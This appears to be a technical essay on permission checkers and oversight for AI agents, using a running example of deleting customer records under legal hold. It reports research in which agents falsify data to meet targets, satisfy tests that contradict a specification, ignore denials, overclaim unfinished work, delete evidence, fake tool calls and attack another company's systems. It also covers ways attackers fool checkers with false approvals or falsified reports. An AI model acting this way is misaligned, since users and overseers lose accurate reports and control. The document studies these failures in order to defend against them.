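An agent can ask about exactly the 409 records it will delete and still get the wrong answer. The list of legal holds may be a day old, or the programmer who coded the seven-year rule may have misunderstood it. The likely mistakes depend on how the checker reaches its verdict. Fixed rules in code are consistent, but they repeat any error the programmer made in translating the policy. A language model used as a judge can interpret a conversation, but it sometimes gets plain facts wrong. A predictor, which forecasts an action's consequences, can warn of harm that no rule covers, but it may miss many dangers.

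### False permits and false denials

A verdict is a false permit if it allows an action that the policy forbids or that is unsafe, and a false denial if it refuses an action that is allowed and safe. For the company, a false permit could destroy evidence in a lawsuit, while a false denial leaves some old records in the database for another week.

Developers often report a checker's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right. When forbidden actions are rare, accuracy mostly reflects permitted ones, as does an agent's overall call rate. Another example compares three invented checkers on the same 1,000 proposed deletions, 20 of which are forbidden. Recall is the share of forbidden deletions that a checker denies, and precision is the share of its denials that are correct.

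| Checker | Forbidden deletions denied | Permitted deletions denied | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98.0% | 0% | No denials |
| Lenient | 8 of 20 | 5 of 980 | 98.3% | 40% | 62% |
| Strict | 19 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 95.0% | 95% | 28% |

The lenient checker has the highest accuracy but permits 12 forbidden deletions. The strict checker permits only one, but it has the lowest accuracy, and more than seven in ten of its denials are wrong. It makes 11 fewer false permits and 44 more false denials than the lenient checker, so it is the better choice if a false permit does more than four times as much harm as a false denial, which is surely the case when the deletion would destroy legal evidence.

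### From written policy to code

People fill in gaps when they read a policy. If a customer closed an account in 2015, reopened it and closed it again in 2022, a person applying the seven-year rule would use the later date, but code uses whichever date field the programmer chose.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured what goes wrong when a language model translates a policy into rules. Their system, which they developed at a company called Corners, works in four steps:

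1. A program splits the written policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, using conditions from a fixed list. It does this five times.
3. Software compares each candidate with the agent's tools and their arguments. It repairs or discards rules that cannot work, and drops any that most of the five runs did not produce.
4. The system writes out the remaining rules, each with its original clause attached.

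A gate then applies the rules to every tool call without using a model. It takes its facts from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims.

Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, a newer version of the τ-bench customer-service tests. Of the 79 candidate rules for the airline, 29 were defective, as were 7 of the 53 for the retailer. The defective rules looked plausible and would have run, and none referred to a nonexistent tool. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two used for authentication, until the agent had authenticated the customer, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Several airline rules required the customer's consent before the agent could look up a flight's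 status.

Software can find such defects by comparing names, but it cannot check whether a rule has the same meaning as its clause. One rule reversed a telecoms policy's clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" by banning payment requests while a bill was overdue, yet it passed the structural checks. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations of an agent that had worked without a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully.

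A replay like this can reveal rules that refuse too much, but not rules that are missing, because a missing rule refuses nothing. To look for missing rules, the researchers wrote a separate set by hand and measured the share of data-changing calls that broke them. The gate reduced that share from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent on the airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent on the retail tasks. Of the 40 retail violations that remained, 21 involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One restricts where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. Another 13 occurred because the consent rule did not cover the tool that changes a customer's address. The handwritten rules also cover only part of each policy, so the true number of violations may be higher.

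Sometimes the policy does not settle which verdict is right. For example, if an agent lists three changes and the customer says yes once, it may be unclear whether the customer has consented to all three. Yu and colleagues first assumed that each change needs its own yes. When they recounted the same conversations with one yes covering the whole list, the airline violation rate without a gate fell from 66.3 to 36.8 per cent. A company has to decide such questions before anyone can judge whether its checker is right.

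The form of a rule also determines the verdict when a fact is missing. If the list of holds fails to load, "Deny if the record is under a hold" lets a deletion through because the checker finds no hold, while "Allow only if the list shows no hold" denies it. The NOMOS compiler gives priority to the second form for clauses about consent and authorisation.

Strict rules can stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks, and how often this happens depends on the work. Yu and colleagues compared two versions of a rule set on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The stricter version refused calls that would write to a target the user had not named. Attacks that carried out a harmful call fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent. Much legitimate work involves people and channels that the agent learns about by reading, and the rule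 could not distinguish these from targets that an attacker had planted.

### A language model as judge

Some policy clauses depend on what people said. The arguments of a booking call, for example, don't show whether the customer agreed to the booking. A checker that sees only the call must therefore return the same verdict with or without consent, and one of those verdicts is wrong. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, estimate that 29 of the 43 requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. Their system is unrelated to the MCP server of the same name.

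Before each call that would change data, a language model reads the whole conversation, the written policy and a checklist for that tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met. If any is not met, it blocks the call and tells the agent what to do next, such as offering the customer insurance. The agent cannot skip this check. The same model served as both agent and judge, in separate runs. The table shows the percentage of 50 airline tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts.

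| Model | No check | Fixed code that reads only the call | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 |

The fixed code made two of the three agents less reliable because it blocked too many legitimate changes. To test whether the conversation made the difference, Kang and colleagues withheld it from a simpler judge that had no checklist. The agent then failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a change, compared with a 26 per cent success rate when the judge had the conversation. The benefit was much smaller outside the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4, the judge added one reliably completed task out of 114 in each of retail and telecoms.

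The judge's false denials are harder to count. In the GPT-5.4 runs, it blocked all 14 calls in tasks where the agent should have refused the customer's request, and about 95 of the 233 calls in tasks where the agent was supposed to make a change. Some of those 95 blocks may have been right, because the agent could have acted before getting the customer's consent. Kang and colleagues labelled each call by the type of task it belonged to, not by whether that call was allowed, so these counts don't show whether the judge's recall was really perfect or how many of its denials were false.

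Yu and colleagues' audit of their handwritten rules provides better evidence about how judges go wrong. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 160 calls and examined the 77 where its verdict differed from the rules' verdict. In 30 of these, the model was wrong about something the conversation record settles. For example, it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation deadline, and it refused cabin changes because passengers might already have flown, although every flight was still in the future. In 3 cases the rules were wrong. Most of the other disagreements were about interpretation, such as whether one "yes" covers several changes. The sample deliberately included many violations, so these counts do not give an error rate for everyday use.

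Kang and colleagues tested whether false claims mislead the judge, using the 24 airline tasks where the agent should refuse. They had the customer claim a supervisor's approval or a completed identity check, or they hid a note saying "pre-approved" in tool results. Without these attacks, the agent with the judge handled all 24 tasks correctly in every attempt. Under the three attacks, it did so in 21, 23 and 22 tasks respectively, compared with 16 to 18 without the judge. The judge is instructed to trust only values that tool results confirm, which probably helps against a customer's claims but not against a false tool result.

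Judges are also slow. When Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard, it made the average conversation take 74 per cent longer, while their gate takes microseconds per call. It makes sense for a company with both kinds of rule to have code check dates, batch sizes and legal holds, and to use a model for questions such as whether the user agreed.

### Predicting what an action will lead to

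Deleting a customer may also delete the customer's invoices, which a rule about customer records may not cover and a judge applying that rule may miss. A predictor might catch this because it starts from the action's effects. Zhao and colleagues offered agents an optional predictor in their first experiment, then tested in a second whether the forecasts were right.

The researchers took recorded runs of the office and household tasks and stopped each one at some point. Each of the seven models tested received the history so far and the next action, and had to predict whether that action, or one a given number of steps later, would break a safety rule. It also had to name the rule. The forecasts went as far as the sixth action in office tasks and the third in household tasks.

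Many of the models had fairly high accuracy but low recall. Most recorded actions were harmless, so a model could be right most of the time by predicting no danger, like the lenient checker in the table. Some models with lower accuracy detected dangers more consistently. A predictor still needs the policy for the task at hand, because recall on household tasks was especially weak when the model had only general safety advice or rules drawn from other tasks.

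For several models, recall fell markedly after the first action, though the decline was not steady and some household results recovered at the third action. With Qwen3.5-27B on office tasks, recall stayed below its first-action level at every later step, whichever rules and method the model used. The researchers also compared forecasting a distant action directly with forecasting each step leading up to it. At the sixth action, with the full rules, the step-by-step method was more accurate but had lower recall, meaning it missed more dangers.

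Part of this decline comes from the difficulty of predicting what the agent will do, which has little to do with judging danger. To predict whether the fifth action will be unsafe, a model must first predict the four steps before it, and the recording contains only one of the paths the agent might have taken. A permission query avoids most of this problem because the agent has already specified the action. The results for the first action are therefore more relevant to permission checks. The later results are a reason not to rely on a single forecast at the start of a long task.

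Even a forecast about the next action can produce a false permit if it identifies a hazard but underrates the risk. In one household run from the first experiment, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulation did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor's output mentioned the live strip but put the risk at 0.45, on the grounds that careful pouring could manage it. The guard blocked only risks of 0.7 or more, so the agent poured, and the run failed its safety check.

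### Checkers that can abstain

A checker that cannot tell whether an action is allowed can abstain instead of guessing. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured the effect of abstaining when checking shell commands, the typed instructions many agents use to operate a computer. The checker tests whether a command's syntax is valid, whether the program exists, and whether the program's help text lists the options used. The test set had 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 that Althoubi had deliberately broken.

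The checker caught 95.8 per cent of the broken commands and rejected 10.0 per cent of the valid ones. The first two tests caught half of the errors and raised no false alarms, because they query the computer directly. Every false alarm came from the third test, when a real option was missing from the list the software extracted from the help text. Althoubi then had the checker abstain on the most ambiguous kind of option, a single dash followed by several letters, such as `-xf`. False alarms fell to 7.0 per cent, and the checker caught just as many errors.

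That improvement had no downside only because none of the broken commands had an error of this kind. In this design, abstaining lets the command run, possibly with a warning, so a command with a real mistake in such an option would still run. Althoubi made the opposite choice for edits to program files, using a tool that rejected an edit when its correct location was uncertain. Only one of 8,320 test edits was then applied in the wrong place unnoticed. However, the tool applied only 51 per cent of single edits to files that had changed in the meantime, compared with 98 per cent for a tool that accepted the closest match. A permission checker can also return "escalate" and leave the decision to a person.

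The mix of commands also makes the checker's alarms look more reliable, because four out of five commands were broken. If only 2 per cent of an agent's commands were broken, about 22 per cent of the alarms would be right at the same error rates. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, all of them valid, so the study doesn't show how well the checker catches the errors agents actually make.

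The method assumes that the agent may make mistakes but is not trying to cause harm. It tests whether a command can run as written, not whether it should be run. For example, `rm -r customers`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, passes all three tests. A hostile agent could easily write valid commands, and so could an honest agent that had misunderstood its task.

### Agreement based on the same false data

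Suppose the company copies the list of legal holds into its customer database every night. The legal department adds a hold at 9:00, and at 10:00 the agent reads the copy, finds no hold and proposes a deletion. Any number of checkers that read the same copy will agree, however good their reasoning is.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that the data are false in 2 per cent of cases and that both the agent and the checker then reach the wrong conclusion. When the data are right, each makes an unrelated mistake 5 per cent of the time. The probability that both are wrong is

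0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.022.

Almost all of this comes from the false data. Adding checkers that use the same data would shrink the second term, but the total could not fall below 2 per cent. A check against the legal department's own list would reduce the first term.

A second opinion can still catch mistakes in reasoning. When Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review its own calls using the judge's policy and checklist, its reliable success on the airline tasks rose from 46 to 50 per cent. A separate run of the same model as judge raised it to 58. But all these reviews drew on the same conversation, so none could have detected that a tool had returned an out-of-date record.

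### Xia's comparison of gates

Besides the agent studies on the simulated electricity network, Xia compared the gates without an agent on the same 1,654 requests to let solar plants export more power. The conventional gate uses the same kind of voltage estimate and computer model that the agents had. It approves a request if the model predicts no voltage above the limit and the measurements are consistent with one another.

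With honest data, this gate approved only 3 per cent of unsafe requests. Xia then had an attacker falsify the plants' reports so that the estimated voltages looked lower, and the gate approved 95 per cent. Its consistency test hardly reacted, because few other sensors measure what happens near the plants, so the estimate follows the plants' own reports closely. If an attacker changes one reading by *a*, the mismatch between that reading and the estimate changes by

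(1 − *ℓ*) × *a*,

where *ℓ*, the reading's leverage, measures how closely the estimate follows it. For the plants' reports of the power they exported, the median value of 1 − *ℓ* was 0.010. Only about 1 per cent of a false change therefore showed up as a mismatch.

Xia's alternative gate uses customers' smart meters, whose readings the attacker cannot change:

1. It runs the conventional checks and stops if they reject the request.
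2. It selects the four metered points where the model predicts the largest rise in voltage.
3. It reads those meters and adds the predicted rise to each reading. If any total exceeds the limit, it rejects the request.
4. It releases a quarter or half of the extra power and compares the change at the meters with the prediction. If they differ too much, it rejects the request.

Rejected requests go to a human operator. The table compares this gate with simpler ones. The first two results columns show the percentage of unsafe requests each gate approved, and the last shows the percentage of safe requests it rejected when all the data were sound.

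| Gate | Unsafe approved, false plant reports | Unsafe approved, wrong phase records | Safe rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 95 | 42 | 3 |
| Conventional, limit lowered by 0.5% | 71 | 13 | 51 |
| Conventional, limit lowered by 1% | 22 | 0 | 100 |
| Asks the plants for their readings again | 94 | 41 | 3 |
| Tests whether the meters match the estimate | 58 | 40 | 4 |
| Adds the predicted rise to the meter readings | 3 | 28 | 21 |
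| The same, with a trial release | 3 | 12 | 22 |

Making the conventional gate stricter was a poor defence. Lowering its limit by 1 per cent made it reject every safe request, yet it still approved 22 per cent of the unsafe ones because the attacker could aim below the new limit. Querying the plants again barely helped, because the attacker repeated the false values. The full alternative gate approved 3.1 per cent of unsafe requests.

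The gate rejected 22 per cent of safe requests, and all the rejected ones were within 1 per cent of the limit, where a small meter error can change the verdict. Before Xia added the trial release, the gate rejected 56 per cent of safe requests within 0.25 per cent of the limit but only about 1 per cent of those between 0.75 and 1 per cent below it. Most real requests would presumably be further from the limit, so the gate would reject far fewer of them.

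Independent readings must also be able to override the suspect data. Xia fed the same four readings into the software that estimates the voltages. With both methods set to reject about the same share of safe requests, the gate approved 31.9 per cent of unsafe requests this way, compared with 8.4 per cent when it used the readings directly. The software blended the true readings with the false reports, so it typically corrected only about a sixth of the error at the metered points. Giving the plants' reports much less weight cut unsafe approvals to 10.4 per cent, but an operator can do that only after deciding which source to distrust.

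### Where the better gate failed

Wrong phase records were harder to handle than false reports. The full gate approved 12 per cent of unsafe requests when the operator's records put a plant on the wrong phase. The meters were accurate, but the gate used the same records to identify each meter's phase, so its evidence was only partly independent. The trial release helped because it tested the model's prediction against what happened, although small trials often produced a difference too slight to distinguish from noise.

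Xia also designed attacks against the new gate. The most successful one made plants report that they were already running close to full output. The model then predicted only a small rise, because the plants appeared to have little power left to add. As a result, the gate added too little to its accurate meter readings and approved 87 per cent of unsafe requests. The remedy was to calculate the rise from the caps the operator had set, which the attacker could not alter. With that change, attacks aimed at the gate still got 20 per cent of unsafe requests through, but only 1.7 per cent of those that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a per cent.

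The company's checker has a similar weakness, because it relies on closing dates that the agent can edit. Reading legal holds from the legal department's own list does not protect the seven-year rule. The checker would also need to take closing dates from a source the agent cannot edit, such as the billing system's record of the final invoice.

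## Whether the agent obeys the verdict and reports it truthfully

Suppose the checker correctly denies the batch of 412 because three of the records are under legal hold. The agent may still delete all 412, even though it knows the rule and received the denial. Or it may leave the three records out of the deletion but tell the user something false about what it checked. Knowing a rule, receiving a verdict, acting on it and reporting it are separate steps, and experiments have found agents that manage one and fail at the next.

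### Knowing a rule and breaking it

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 meet the medical criteria. An agent based on Minimax-M2.7 called the results of 25 other patients possible "data entry errors", without evidence, and falsified them. Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to reach the target and another that only makes clear that a good result would help.

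Li and colleagues ran 12 models and had a panel of other models score each run. Of 950 valid runs, 298 (31 per cent) contained an intentional violation. Claude Opus 4.7 had none in 80 runs, while Grok-4.20 had violations in 63 per cent of its runs. The researchers then asked each model, in a separate query, to judge its own runs. The models called 247 of the 298 violating runs (83 per cent) unethical. Rates for individual models ranged from 61 to 96 per cent.

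These judgments came after the event, from a model with no other task. They show that the model could recognise the violation, but not that the agent had considered it while working. A permission check might help because it raises the question before the agent acts.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares judgment and action more directly. Under pressure, the open model OLMo-3 took an action it had judged wrong in 19 per cent of 126 scenarios, compared with 10 per cent without the pressure and 58 per cent when an operator explicitly ordered the action. The researchers had selected the scenarios by how the model acted in them, so 19 per cent is not an estimate for everyday use. The margins of error for the 19 and 10 per cent figures also overlap, but the effect of the order is much clearer. For the company, a user who insists on deleting all 412 records may be a greater risk than a target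 for the number of deletions.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) uses the term "agentic pressure" to describe when an agent has fewer and fewer workable options while the consequences of failure get worse. Agents under this pressure may still reason fluently about the policy but reinterpret it so they can continue the task. A denial can add to the pressure because it removes an option, and the agent may then look for another way to get the same result.

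Sometimes the agent has not been told which instruction takes priority. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents received a specification and tests that contradicted it. Their instructions were to follow the specification, but also said the work would be accepted once all tests passed. The agents rarely denied the contradiction, but five of the models chose to satisfy the tests. One agent wrote, "It's not ideal, but it's the only way to make all tests pass". When the researchers added a sentence stating which took priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes.

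The company could add a similar sentence to its prompt: "If the checker denies a deletion, leave those records alone, even if the clean-up stays unfinished." Adding it takes almost no effort and removes one reason for the agent to disobey. But like any rule in a prompt, it cannot block the deletion if the agent disobeys anyway.

### How agents reacted to optional forecasts

In the optional condition of their first experiment, Zhao and colleagues recorded what agents did after they asked for a forecast. These are the results for the digital office tasks:

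| Model | Forecasts followed by a changed action | Unsafe actions corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.3% | 12.5% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 89.9% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 88.1% | 0.0% |

The two columns have different denominators. The first is a share of the forecasts that the researchers could link to a following proposal, so a run with five such forecasts counts five times. The second is a "recorded unsafe-to-safe correction percentage", and its definition does not specify which cases it is a percentage of. Its values match one in eight, one in five and one in six, so each may be based on very few cases.

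Zhao and colleagues reasonably conclude that reacting to a forecast is different from using it correctly. But the table does not show that agents ignored nine warnings out of ten, because most of the actions the agents asked about may already have been safe, leaving little to correct. The researchers also counted any difference in the next proposal as a change, even if it was unrelated to safety.

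Neither column measures *p*₄, the probability that the agent obeys a correct verdict. Measuring it would require counting the explicit denials and how often the agent went ahead despite them. None of these experiments with optional checks provides those counts.

The recorded reasoning also shows some agents using a forecast as reassurance. The agent that consulted the predictor before filing a compliance report received a risk score of zero and filed the report it had asked about. The benchmark's evaluator then recorded a breach of an access rule in that run. The agent had followed the predictor's advice, so better obedience would not have helped.

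### Forecasts with the meaning removed

Zhao and colleagues' third experiment returned to the required condition, with its guard, to test whether agents use what a forecast contains. The researchers altered the forecasts in five ways. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, garbled its key words, replaced it with filler of about the same length, or reversed the forecast so that it predicted safety instead of danger and vice versa. In a sixth condition, they replaced the forecast with the result of trying the action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment.

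The table shows the main results for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks, with both scores out of 100.

| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

When given unrelated text instead of a proper explanation, an agent whose action had been blocked might read only that the workspace contained several folders and documents. It still scored higher on safety than it did with a proper explanation. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that agents do not base their decisions faithfully on the forecasts.

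However, four of the five alterations, including the unrelated text, left in place the predictor's original judgment of whether the action was risky. The guard could still block the action based on that judgment, even though the agent no longer received the reason. For Qwen, then, the blocking may have provided most of the protection, while the explanation helped the agent finish its work.

An agent can score well on safety by completing hardly anything, because it then has few chances to break a rule. When the forecast was reversed, the guard tended to refuse actions predicted to be safe and allow those predicted to be dangerous, yet the safety score rose to 90.1. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the reversed forecast produced a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

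Like Qwen, GLM-5.3-Flash had a higher safety score and a lower completion score when the explanation was missing, unrelated or garbled. For Gemini, the same three changes lowered both scores, which suggests that the content of the forecasts did affect its behavior.

Sandbox results did not eliminate violations by Qwen, GLM or Gemini either. Compared with normal forecasts, they slightly lowered the safety scores of Qwen and GLM but raised Gemini's from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly increased its completion. The remaining violations don't necessarily mean that the agents ignored the results, because each result covers only one action and a later action can break a different rule.

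A check could therefore work partly by making the agent look again, whatever the verdict contains. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested this possibility with a placebo. Its system, JevAct, checks calls that would change data before they run and sends suspicious ones back to the agent with feedback. The placebo sent every such call back once without examining it. The researchers ran 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench three times each and counted the tasks that the agent completed correctly every time:

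| Agent | No check | Placebo | Real check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 28% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32% | 42% | 42% |

GPT-4.1 gained almost nothing from the placebo, so the verdicts mattered for that model. For gpt-oss-120b, a second look and randomly placed flags each helped as much as the real check. This is close to a test with a dummy check, although JevAct intervenes without waiting for the agent to ask.

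A company can run the same comparison on its own agent. If a dummy checker prevents ordinary mistakes as well as the real one, the company should repeat the test on records under legal hold, where the agent cannot avoid a mistake just by taking a second look.

### Verdicts that an agent may contest

Since checkers make mistakes, some designs let the agent disagree. JevAct handles a disputed call as follows:

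1. The agent proposes a call that would change data. Code compares it with earlier tool results, and a decision model, which returns probabilities instead of text, answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation.
2. If the check flags the call, the software discards it and tells the agent what seems wrong. The agent can correct the call, ask the user for missing information or explain why it cannot fulfil the request. If it believes the call was right, it may submit it again.
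3. The software checks the new proposal. After a second flag, the feedback directs the agent to reply to the user instead of calling the tool.
4. The agent's next proposal runs without another check.

An agent that submits the same call to JevAct three times in a row will get it through. The researchers chose this limit so that the check could not block an agent indefinitely. The limit makes JevAct stricter than an advisory check but weaker than a binding gate.

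Whether the agent should win such a dispute depends on how often the check's flags are wrong. In a test on 260 labelled airline calls, the decision model flagged 32 of 101 incorrect calls and 2 of 159 correct ones. An agent that contested all 34 flags would therefore have been wrong about 32 of them. But if only 2 per cent of calls were incorrect, the same error rates would make about two in three flags false, and the agent would usually be right to object. This estimate is rough because the sample had only two false alarms.

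We don't know how agents use the right to resubmit, because JevAct does not store the proposals it discards. Its records therefore cannot show how often an agent repeated a flagged call unchanged, or how often it was right to do so. Any company that allows objections should keep the proposals it discards.

An objection could also trigger a new check instead of automatic approval. Suppose the legal department lifts a hold at 10:05, five minutes after a denial. If the agent sends the query again, the checker reads the current list of holds and allows the deletion. If the hold is still in place, the denial stands however often the agent asks, and any remaining disagreement can go to a person. Letting the third attempt through may be tolerable for a change that staff can reverse, but it is a poor rule for deleting records that a court may need.

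### Claims of work that did not happen

After the clean-up, the agent may tell the user, "I checked and it was allowed." The user will probably believe it, since few people check such a message against the agent's calls.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' statements of this kind with records of their tool calls. They asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of documents or code and to report what the review had covered. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent, yet in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unread. The final reports from those 774 incomplete reviews were as follows:

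| What the report told the user | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| It did not disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| It admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

Four in five of these reports were therefore misleading, with rates from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough work because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to every job. But a batch of 412 records is long and tedious enough that an agent might check only some of them and still report on the whole batch.

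Developers have noticed the same behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports published with its models) for the Claude 5 family include scores for "false completion claims". In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents (agents it has delegated work to) without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

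False reports are also common in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents wrote for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved and another 6 per cent misreported the result of a check.

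Two of their cases resemble mistakes an agent could make with a permission check. One agent ran a code checker but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". Those lines showed only that the check had run, but the agent reported "All clean", and a later check found an error. Another agent reported that a new version of a website was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result, though real, was for the previous version. The company's agent could similarly treat any reply from the permission check as an approval, or cite the verdict on 409 records after deleting 412.

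An agent's report can mislead by omitting a problem as much as by denying it. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studied coding agents in projects with a planted file that a program could load in place of a genuine library. The planted code ran in 62 trials. Agents expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of those trials, but only 13 final reports mentioned the issue. Three of the 13 denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. The files were not reliable evidence either, because some agents had deleted or overwritten the trace that the code left.

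The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in a two-week trial with 20 AI researchers. In several cases, agents with email and file access reported completing tasks when the system's state showed they had not.

An agent can misreport its work without intending to deceive. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward a convincing report of success because the grader cannot distinguish it from actual success. They did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that more capable models within a family were no more honest about unfinished work.

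### Training models to confess

If training rewards a model for appearing to succeed, one remedy is to reward honesty separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a second output, the confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

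In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, including "(12)" after a first sentence of 11 words. The counts falsely implied that the model had checked the sentence lengths. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of all cases, including those with no violation. If it had broken instructions in 20 per cent of cases, for example, it would have concealed or overlooked 22 per cent of its violations.

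OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, which became less accurate. Its confessions became more accurate, even though an equally weak grader scored them. OpenAI suggests that admitting the exploit was the easiest way to earn the reward for confessions.

In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, four OpenAI researchers compare confessions to an "anonymous tip line" that lets the model report itself and still keep the reward for its original answer. This protects honesty, but it also means the confession doesn't discourage the violation. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it, and calls the work a proof of concept.

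Such training may not carry over to every task. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier trained its o3 model to make fewer false claims by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet 93.6 per cent of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. Those agents were writing ordinary reports, not confessions, so the result does not test the newer method.

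For a permission check, a confession could answer questions such as "Did you send a query before every deletion?" and "Did you carry out anything that the checker had denied?" An agent can answer these from its own context, but it cannot confess to deleting a record that was under a hold if it never knew about the hold. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from this kind of ignorance or from confusion about the instructions.

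A confession may also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models would reveal implanted quirks. A control model without those quirks also produced a specific, alarming confession, and the question largely shaped what it said. An admission is a good reason to check the logs, but it should not replace them.

### Comparing the agent's account with logs

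"I checked and it was allowed" contains more than one claim, and a different record can test each:

| What the user takes it to mean | Record that can test it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a query | The checker's query log | Whether the query described the real action |
| The verdict was "allow" | The verdict stored with the query | Whether the verdict was right |
| The agent did only what the verdict allowed | The database's log, compared with the query by record number | What the agent did through systems that keep no such log |
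| No customer's rights were affected | None of these logs | The whole question |

An "allow" verdict counts only if the agent requested it before acting. A query at 10:04 does not authorize a deletion at 10:03, even if both appear in the logs. If the query log is complete, an action with no matching query shows that the agent skipped the check. A self-report that doesn't mention a check does not show this, because the agent may have run the check and left it out.

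Logs are better evidence than an agent's own account only if the agent cannot write to them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues. An auditor who trusted those transcripts would still have been relying on the agents' own account.

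The record can also be wrong when the agent is honest. In an experiment in *Hearsay* (2026), software between the agent and its tests changed a failed result into a pass, both in what the agent read and in the record of the run. An honest agent could then report that the test had passed. Comparing the record with a log of the program's requests to the operating system exposed the false result in all 11 runs where the change took effect and raised no alarm in 14 runs without a change.

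Software can do some of this reading. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the records of the work. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60 per cent when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. For a claim about a permission check, a program can do the main comparison without a language model, because it only has to match record numbers, verdicts and times.

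The agent's account is still useful for what the logs lack, such as why it chose those records or where it was unsure. For facts the logs do record, the company can require the agent to cite the query, writing "The checker allowed 409 records in `q-72`" instead of "I checked and it was allowed." Anyone can then look up the verdict. An even safer option is for the host application to copy the verdict and the list of deleted records from the logs into the message.

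## Asking a person to decide

The company's policy requires a person to decide on some deletions, even when the checker has all the relevant information. For the batch of 600 records, the checker returned "escalate", so the agent had to send the records manager an escalation request, which is a tool call that passes a decision to a person or another authority. An agent can also send one on its own initiative if it doubts its judgment or meets an unforeseen problem. The request protects the records only if the agent recognises when to ask and the manager looks at the request before answering.

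### What counts as an escalation request

Agents also ask questions, refuse tasks and request more access, and all of these messages may arrive in the same chat window. They differ in who ends up deciding:

| Message | Example | Who decides what to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation request | "May I delete these 600 records?" | The records manager |
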